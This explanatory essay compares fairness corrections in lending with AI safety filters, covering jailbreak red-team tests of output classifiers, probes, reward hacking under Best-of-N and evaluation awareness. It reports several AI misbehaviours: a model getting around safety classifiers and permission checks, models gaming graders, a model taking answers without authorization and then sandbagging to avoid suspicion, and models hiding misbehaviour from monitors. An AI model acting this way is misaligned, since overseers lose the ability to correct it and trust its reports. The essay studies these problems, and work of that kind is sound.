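The output classifier produces a new score after every token. Each score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, based on the part written so far. If a score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer there. A single high score is enough, so by the end of training the engineers judged the classifier on its highest score so far:

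score after t tokens = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

Here pₜ is the estimate after token t. Suppose the estimates for an answer are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.6 stops the answer at the third token, which is a wrongful refusal if the answer was harmless. A threshold of 0.8 lets the answer finish, so the filter misses it if it was harmful.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that stopped the most attacks within set limits on wrongful refusals. One limit was an increase of at most half a percentage point on a collection of longer conversations. As with a lender's cutoff, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better classifier.

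### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues first tested a very strict prototype. They invited 405 people to try to defeat it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed the model answering all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

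The researchers then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different versions of the model. The prompts succeeded 16 percent of the time against a model without safety training and 14 percent against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2 percent, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5 percent. On these prompts, the classifiers therefore reduced the success rate far more than safety training did. The comparison covers only one model from 2024, and participants had reworded many of their questions until they were barely harmful, which probably explains why the success rate was low even without safety training.

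A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It blocked 95 percent of automated attacks seeking information about chemical weapons, including kinds of attack absent from its training, while the model alone blocked 14 percent. It added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That increase is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points.

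Attackers tested this later version less thoroughly than the prototype, so its 95 percent figure and the prototype's thousands of hours of testing are evidence about different systems. Sharma and colleagues had reported no universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty found one.

### Cheaper filters in 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made two main changes. Their classifier evaluates each answer together with the question, because some answers are hard to judge alone. They also added a first check that uses much less compute, so that the classifier evaluates only the exchanges this check flags as suspicious.

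The first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes while it writes. For a medium-sized model, a probe takes roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than even a small separate classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, cites several other studies that use probes in this way. In Anthropic's system, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determined whether that traffic was blocked.

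| System | Computation, relative to the older filter | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Adds a small classifier in front | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Uses a probe in front instead | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large. Anthropic reports that the final system uses about 1 percent as much computation as the model itself.

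The gain in security is less certain. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and made 198,000 attempts, which exposed one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the older filter's rate, that many attempts would have exposed three or four serious weaknesses, so finding only one could be luck. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged that experts working outside the bounty program, with automated tools and a lot of effort, had found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small classifier in front.

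Anthropic says refusals fell 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, however, the older filter flagged 0.073 percent of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The 0.05 percent comes from a month in which the new filter ran on real traffic without blocking anything. It is not a false positive rate, because it counts every flagged exchange, including any the filter flagged correctly.

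These tests concern people who want help with weapons, so they provide little evidence about whether a filter would catch a model misbehaving on its own initiative. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use and found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These and a few related behaviors appeared in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses.

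### Small error rates, large numbers

Suppose a company handles 100 million exchanges a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. Its filter catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of the rest. Each day it blocks 950 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones, so 98 percent of the exchanges it blocks are harmless. With a false positive rate of 0.38 percent, it would block about 380,000 harmless exchanges a day. To block no more harmless exchanges than harmful ones, it would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000.

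False alarms are a bigger problem in long tasks. If an AI agent needs 1,000 harmless exchanges to finish a job and each has an independent 0.05 percent chance of a false alarm, the filter will interrupt 39 percent of such jobs at least once. In practice, false alarms cluster around certain subjects, so most jobs would finish uninterrupted and a few would be blocked repeatedly.

A company may still think this worthwhile if a single missed exchange could help someone make a weapon. The company can also make each mistaken flag less disruptive for users. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, so the user gets a weaker answer rather than none.

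Another option is to flag conversations for review without blocking them. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation right after responding. At a 1 percent false positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. A blocking filter with that false positive rate would stop about a million harmless exchanges a day in the example, whereas a false flag only adds a conversation to a queue that reviewers can sort by priority. But because flagging happens after the response, a user with bad intentions already has the answer.

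### Whose requests the filter blocks

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between users. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. The people who had labeled the training data were partly responsible. In an experiment, labelers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was in this dialect. A year earlier, Lucas Dixon and colleagues had shown that a classifier could rate harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because "gay" appeared so often in abusive comments in its training data.

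Both studies tested older and simpler classifiers that detected insults, and a filter for weapons questions may not share their faults. Sharma and colleagues' translated and reworded examples might also help a filter cope with different ways of writing. But the overall refusal rates for Anthropic's filters don't show whether they wrongly block some dialects more often than others. Suppose 5 percent of harmless requests are in one dialect, and a filter wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of them and 0.05 percent of all others. The overall rate is 0.0525 percent, close to the 0.05 percent it would be if the filter blocked that dialect no more often than the rest. To find the gap, a developer would have to compare false positive rates between dialects, just as an auditor compares them between groups of borrowers.

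The differences developers have measured recently are between subject areas. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions. Anthropic deliberately released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it thought the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. This hindered students, patients, doctors and biologists. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through a task. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93 to 56 percent, apparently because of its safeguards.

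In August 2026, Anthropic fixed part of the problem without changing the model. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related blocks by about 85 percent. The filter still covers professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests but did not report how many it missed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser standard.

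Cybersecurity shows a similar pattern. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive programming, such as fixing known flaws, than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5 does. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at cyberattacks.

Users can complain about a wrongful block only if they know it happened. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized over Fable 5's safeguards on developing advanced language models and decided to make them visible to users. The FTC's objection to undisclosed changes in a model's answers could also apply to a hidden filter.

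### Traffic the filter never sees

A filter, however accurate, protects only the exchanges that pass through it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had access. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. When Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests, so there is little sign of misuse.

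Publishing a model's weights makes the same gap permanent. The filter runs on the developer's servers, and people who run the model on their own computers don't have to run it. The developer can't make them use the filter, update it for them or see what they ask. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, share the same weights, and anyone who had those weights could run the model without either set of filters. For open models, developers have to rely on protections built into the weights, for example by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

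Output filters also have a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient external filter is enough for some models. Ball and colleagues grant that the model in their main proof may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, as in a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Their result is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop everything. It does not show how well filters work on the models that companies deploy, or how often a particular filter will fail, which developers can learn only by testing it. It also concerns only filters with no access to a model's internals, so it does not directly cover a system like Cunningham and colleagues',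 whose probe reads those internals.

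## Do the fairness findings carry over to alignment?

Correcting a model's outputs after training does well in lending under conditions that language models often fail to meet. The fairness findings may therefore not carry over to alignment, even though an output filter's threshold works much like a lender's cutoff. If they did, Cruz and Hardt's benchmark would support training the most capable model possible and correcting its outputs afterwards.

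### Published links between the fields

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared giving an AI system a goal with writing a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Developers' goals for AI systems have gaps too, because nobody can foresee every situation. The paper described fairness and bias as "fundamentally alignment problems", since researchers such as Hardt and colleagues were trying to make algorithms follow a complicated human goal. On this view fairness is one part of alignment, but a method that works for fairness may not work for alignment as a whole.

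Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, called biased algorithms a case of "social value misalignment", meaning that the systems do not match what a society wants from them. They noted that alignment research mostly considers one person instructing one system. Fairness researchers were already working on technology that affects many people with different values, so the two fields could learn from each other. One difference they described is that whether an AI system is compassionate depends on what it would do across a wide range of circumstances, which no limited set of decisions can settle.

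In April 2026, Tang, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) held *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems*, a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR. The call for papers, Tang's *ICLR 2026 AFAA Workshop* (2026), invited work on topics including trade-offs between fairness, alignment and performance. Ferrara proposed one such project for language models, which developers often train on people's ratings of answers. A statistical model of the raters' prejudices could keep those prejudices out of the training. Ferrara warned that this correction might conflict with other alignment goals, and left open how large the conflict might be.

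These authors argue that fairness and alignment share problems and could share methods. None of them claims that the best stage for a fairness correction is also the best stage for an alignment intervention. That inference is only as good as the match between conditions in the two fields.

### Measuring the target

Hardt and colleagues advised choosing a reliable outcome before anything else, because their correction treats the recorded outcomes as the truth. A lender can count who repaid, but a developer who wants honest or helpful answers has no equivalent record. Many developers use a reward model, which is trained to predict how good an answer is and makes mistakes.

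Best-of-N is a late correction that generates N answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but gets a top score. With 10 answers, the chance of returning such an answer is 1 percent. With 100 it is about 10 percent, and with 1,000 it is 63 percent. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of decline on school mathematics problems. As N grew, accuracy rose at first and then fell, even though the reward model gave the chosen answers high scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing too hard for an imperfect reward inevitably makes answers worse.

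Huang and colleagues also designed a selection method that avoids the decline by limiting how far the selected answers can differ from the model's usual ones. The method makes better use of a flawed reward model, but it cannot add what the reward model misses.

Cruz and Hardt's ranking has no direct equivalent in alignment without a trusted measure of properties such as honesty. They compared methods at the same gap in error rates, but nobody can yet set two language models to the same true level of honesty and compare their capabilities. A filter against help with chemical weapons is closer to the lending case, because people can define what counts as help and label examples.

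### Whether there is a good answer to select

Late correction also works only if the model's outputs still contain the necessary information. Woodworth and colleagues' lending model was accurate, but it couldn't be fixed afterward because its outputs lacked that information. Similarly, a language model must produce good answers often enough for a later step to find them.

Huang and colleagues measured this with a coverage number, C. If the ideal response to a question is one particular answer, and the model gives that answer with probability p, then C = 1/p. They proved that for any selection method there are cases where the expected quality falls short of the ideal by at least

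1/4 × √(C × mean squared error of the reward model)

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the reward model's mean squared error is 0.0004, or a typical error of 0.02. If the language model gives the ideal answer once in 100 attempts, the worst-case shortfall in quality is at least 0.05. If it does so once in 2,500 attempts, the shortfall is at least 0.25. A reward model can be completely wrong about an answer that rare and still have the same average error. Generating more answers does not remove this worst-case shortfall.

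Hardt and colleagues proved that lenders lose little by correcting a score that is already close to ideal. Huang and colleagues' result is a reason for caution when the starting point is far from ideal. Together, the two results suggest that "train for capability, then correct" is poor advice when the desired conduct is rare in the model's outputs, because training first has to make that conduct more common.

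A filter that only blocks answers avoids this limit because it can stop a harmful answer even if the model can't produce a good one. When it does, the user gets a refusal or another model's answer. So the model's ability to produce a good answer matters much less for preventing a few kinds of harm than for getting an agent to do a difficult task honestly.

### A changing population

Fairness corrections can fail when a bank moves to another state, but the bank still knows whom it lends to. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a general-purpose language model has no defined population like this. Its training data is text rather than a table of people, and people use it for all kinds of tasks. The right treatment of a protected attribute also depends on the task. A lender may want to exclude gender, while a doctor needs to know whether a patient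 is pregnant. A model would be of little use if it lacked every attribute that is sensitive in some setting.

Fairness does not compose, meaning that a system made of fair parts can be unfair. Suppose a company screens applicants with two models, each of which passes half of each group, and advances only those who pass both. If the same people in group 0 pass both models, half of that group advances. If passing one model is unrelated to passing the other in group 1, only a quarter of that group advances. Language-model safeguards face a similar problem, since a filter that checks answers one at a time can pass every piece of a harmful project.

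What counts as aligned can change too. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI system helping a drug company improve a protein's binding. The work is harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a very similar interaction. He also argues that wide use of AI may shift the norms people use to judge it, much as lending changes who can repay later.

Engineers therefore can't treat a correction at any stage as permanent. This strengthens the case for filters, which developers can update without retraining the main model. But updating a filter requires labeled examples of the new problem, just as a bank needs new repayment records to restore equalized odds.

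Anthis and colleagues did not prove their claims mathematically, and they think developers can still evaluate a model for a particular use. A company that uses a chatbot only to screen résumés can define its applicants and measure error rates much as a bank does.

### People who try to defeat the correction

Someone attacking a chatbot can often make hundreds of attempts and learn from each refusal. Loan applicants may also try to improve their scores, but they rarely get so many chances to learn from refusals. If a filter misses 5 percent of attacks and an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 percent. Real attempts are not independent, so fifty versions of one failed trick may all fail, while an attacker who learns from failures may succeed sooner.

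Großmann cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's 2026 study of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Classifiers did little better than chance against attacks that manipulated the context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued that any fixed policy will either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests. Ball and colleagues' theorem about external filters supports a similar conclusion.

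A lender can test its cutoffs on applicants whose data it set aside and expect similar error rates among new ones, but an AI developer cannot rely on this when attackers choose the inputs. However, attackers also get past training, and in Sharma and colleagues' tests on one model, classifiers stopped far more attacks than safety training did. The presence of attackers is therefore a reason to distrust average error rates at every stage, but it does not show that training is the better place to intervene.

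### Models that adapt to the check

A filter that a developer adds after training leaves the model unchanged, just as moving a cutoff leaves a credit score unchanged. The comparison fails if developers use the filter's outputs to train the next version, or if the model can detect when it is being checked.

Großmann cites research in which training models against a monitor of their written reasoning encouraged them to hide misbehavior. In another experiment he cites, monitoring became less reliable when agents knew about it. Højmark and colleagues studied how often models think about what is judging them. On tests designed to bring this out, two versions of o3 without safety training reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and chose the action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached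 to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's tests in which a version of Claude Mythos got unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

If models adapt to a filter, its past success is weaker evidence that it will keep working, and a developer can no longer treat the model and the filter as separate parts. Adversarial debiasing, a method from fairness research, also trains a model against a check. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, a new classifier recovered demographic information that the adversary had missed. A developer who trains a model against one monitor should therefore test the result with another monitor that was not used in training.

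### Two causal stories with the same statistics

Even with perfect records and a fixed population, a lender cannot learn everything from the records. Hardt and colleagues proved this with their two constructed cases, which assume different relationships between group, repayment and a score. They coded both the group A and the outcome Y as 1 or −1, where Y = 1 means the person repays. Each group contains half of the applicants.

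In the first story, group membership itself predicts repayment, and 88 percent of group 1 repays compared with 12 percent of group −1. The bank sees two features. One is a stand-in for the group, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, and always equals A. The other is a financial record, X, which equals Y plus random noise from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best predictor adds them together:

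R = A + X

This score profiles people by group. A fair alternative uses only the financial record, X, which satisfies equalized odds because it depends on the group only through repayment.

In the second story, income determines the chance of repayment, and the group has no further effect. Income is on an arbitrary scale centered on zero. For 88 percent of people, it comes from a normal curve centered on 2 in group 1 and on −2 in group −1. For the rest of both groups, the curve is centered on 0. The odds that a person with income Z repays are e^(2Z) to 1. The best score is R = Z, which most people would find much less objectionable. It still violates equalized odds. The best score that satisfies the criterion is Z − A, where A is the group number, which subtracts a point from everyone in group 1 and adds a point to everyone in group −1.

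The two stories produce identical statistics:

1. **The score has the same distribution in each group.** In the first story, R in group 1 is 1 + Y + noise. It is centered on 2 for the 88 percent who repay and on 0 for the others, exactly like income in the second story. The same holds for group −1.
2. **The score predicts repayment equally well.** In the first story, the group contributes odds of e^(2A) and the record multiplies them by e^(2X), which gives e^(2R). In the second story the odds are also e^(2R). Once R is known, the group adds no information in either story.
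3. **The fair score is R − A in both.** In the first story this is the financial record, and in the second it is income adjusted for group.

Each combination of group, outcome and the two scores therefore has the same probability in both stories, so no test that uses only those quantities can distinguish the two stories.

Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have R = 0.5 and a 73 percent chance of repaying. The fair score is −0.5 for the applicant in group 1 and 1.5 for the applicant in group −1, so a cutoff of zero approves only the applicant in group −1. In the first story, that applicant has the better financial record, and the other has the same R only because of group membership. In the second story, the two have the same income, and the bank refuses the applicant in group 1 because of their group. A regulator might approve of the correction in the first story and object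 to it in the second, even though the data would be the same in both.

Seeing the features does not solve the problem unless someone knows what they mean. Hardt and colleagues showed that all three features could appear in one dataset, with income equal to the sum of the other two, and that either causal story would fit the data. An experiment could distinguish the two stories. Raising people's incomes would increase repayment in the second story, while changing the language they speak at home would change the score but not repayment in the first. Banks can seldom run such experiments on applicants.

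### Different motives, similar answers

Language models raise a similar problem when two motives lead to the same answers. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, describes it in terms close to Hardt and colleagues'. If two hypotheses about a model's alignment give the same probability to everything an evaluator could observe, no result of the evaluation is evidence for one over the other. His theorem concerns models that can detect signs of being tested. To illustrate this, he fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when a prompt clearly signaled an evaluation, and its behavior changed when the prompt only implied one.

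The parallel with lending is exact at this level because in both results, different causes produce the same distribution of data. The parallel is also exact for the grader-following and developer-following models that Højmark and colleagues tried to separate, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

The parallel with Hardt and colleagues' example is looser for the models that Baines and colleagues trained as trading clerks. The model that usually followed the charter and the one that usually hired the cheapest crew gave similar answers in conversation. But those answers were not provably identical, and asking the models to assign crews immediately revealed the difference. The conversation tests measured what the models said about the charter, which was a poor guide to what they did. A better test solved that problem, whereas no test on the same quantities could do so in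 Hardt and colleagues' example.

The consequences differ too. In the two lending stories, the bank makes the same decisions about the same scores, and the disagreement is over whether those decisions are fair. Two models with different motives may behave differently once conditions change, so the hidden difference can cause new harm. But researchers can experiment on a model far more easily than a bank can experiment on its applicants. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about their graders. They used fine-tuning because some models treated a preference stated in the prompt as a test, and one sided with the user on the grounds that graders would reward it.

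Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioral tests can find a model's failures and establish bounds on its behavior under the tested conditions. Hardt and colleagues similarly meant their criteria to uncover problems, not to certify fairness. This matters when choosing a stage, because a good test score after midtraining does not show that the documents changed the model's motives. A filter can work without knowing those motives, but it can act only on the evidence of harm that reaches it.

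### Does the comparison mislead?

A critic could say that the two fields solve different problems. A fairness method keeps a known statistic within a limit for one type of decision. Once a bank has equalized its true positive rates, it has met equal opportunity by definition. No list of rates defines good conduct for an agent that spends a day writing software. Gabriel and Ghazavi would add that the agent's disposition matters as well as its past decisions. Anthis and colleagues strengthen the objection. If equalized odds does not extend to general-purpose language models, a ranking of methods for achieving it can hardly help developers make those models honest.

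The best reply is that the known statistic is only a stand-in for the real goal. A bank that uses equalized odds wants to treat people fairly. The statistic fails to measure this if prejudiced loan officers produced the recorded outcomes, and the two causal stories show that it can miss something important even when the records are perfect. In Großmann's example from word embeddings, a well-known debiasing method removed the association between "receptionist" and women but kept the one between "queen" and women, and someone had to judge which associations were legitimate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such gaps between a stated objective and what people value "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Engineers in both fields therefore have to choose where to intervene while relying on an imperfect measure.

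The reply shows that fairness researchers have faced a version of the same difficulty, but this does not mean their ranking of the stages carries over to alignment. Cruz and Hardt could rank methods because they had a measure they were willing to hold fixed. AI developers have a similar measure only for narrow targets, such as refusing to help with chemical weapons. For that target, they could take one base model, tune a training method and a filter to the same rate of wrongful refusals, and count how many attacks succeed against each.
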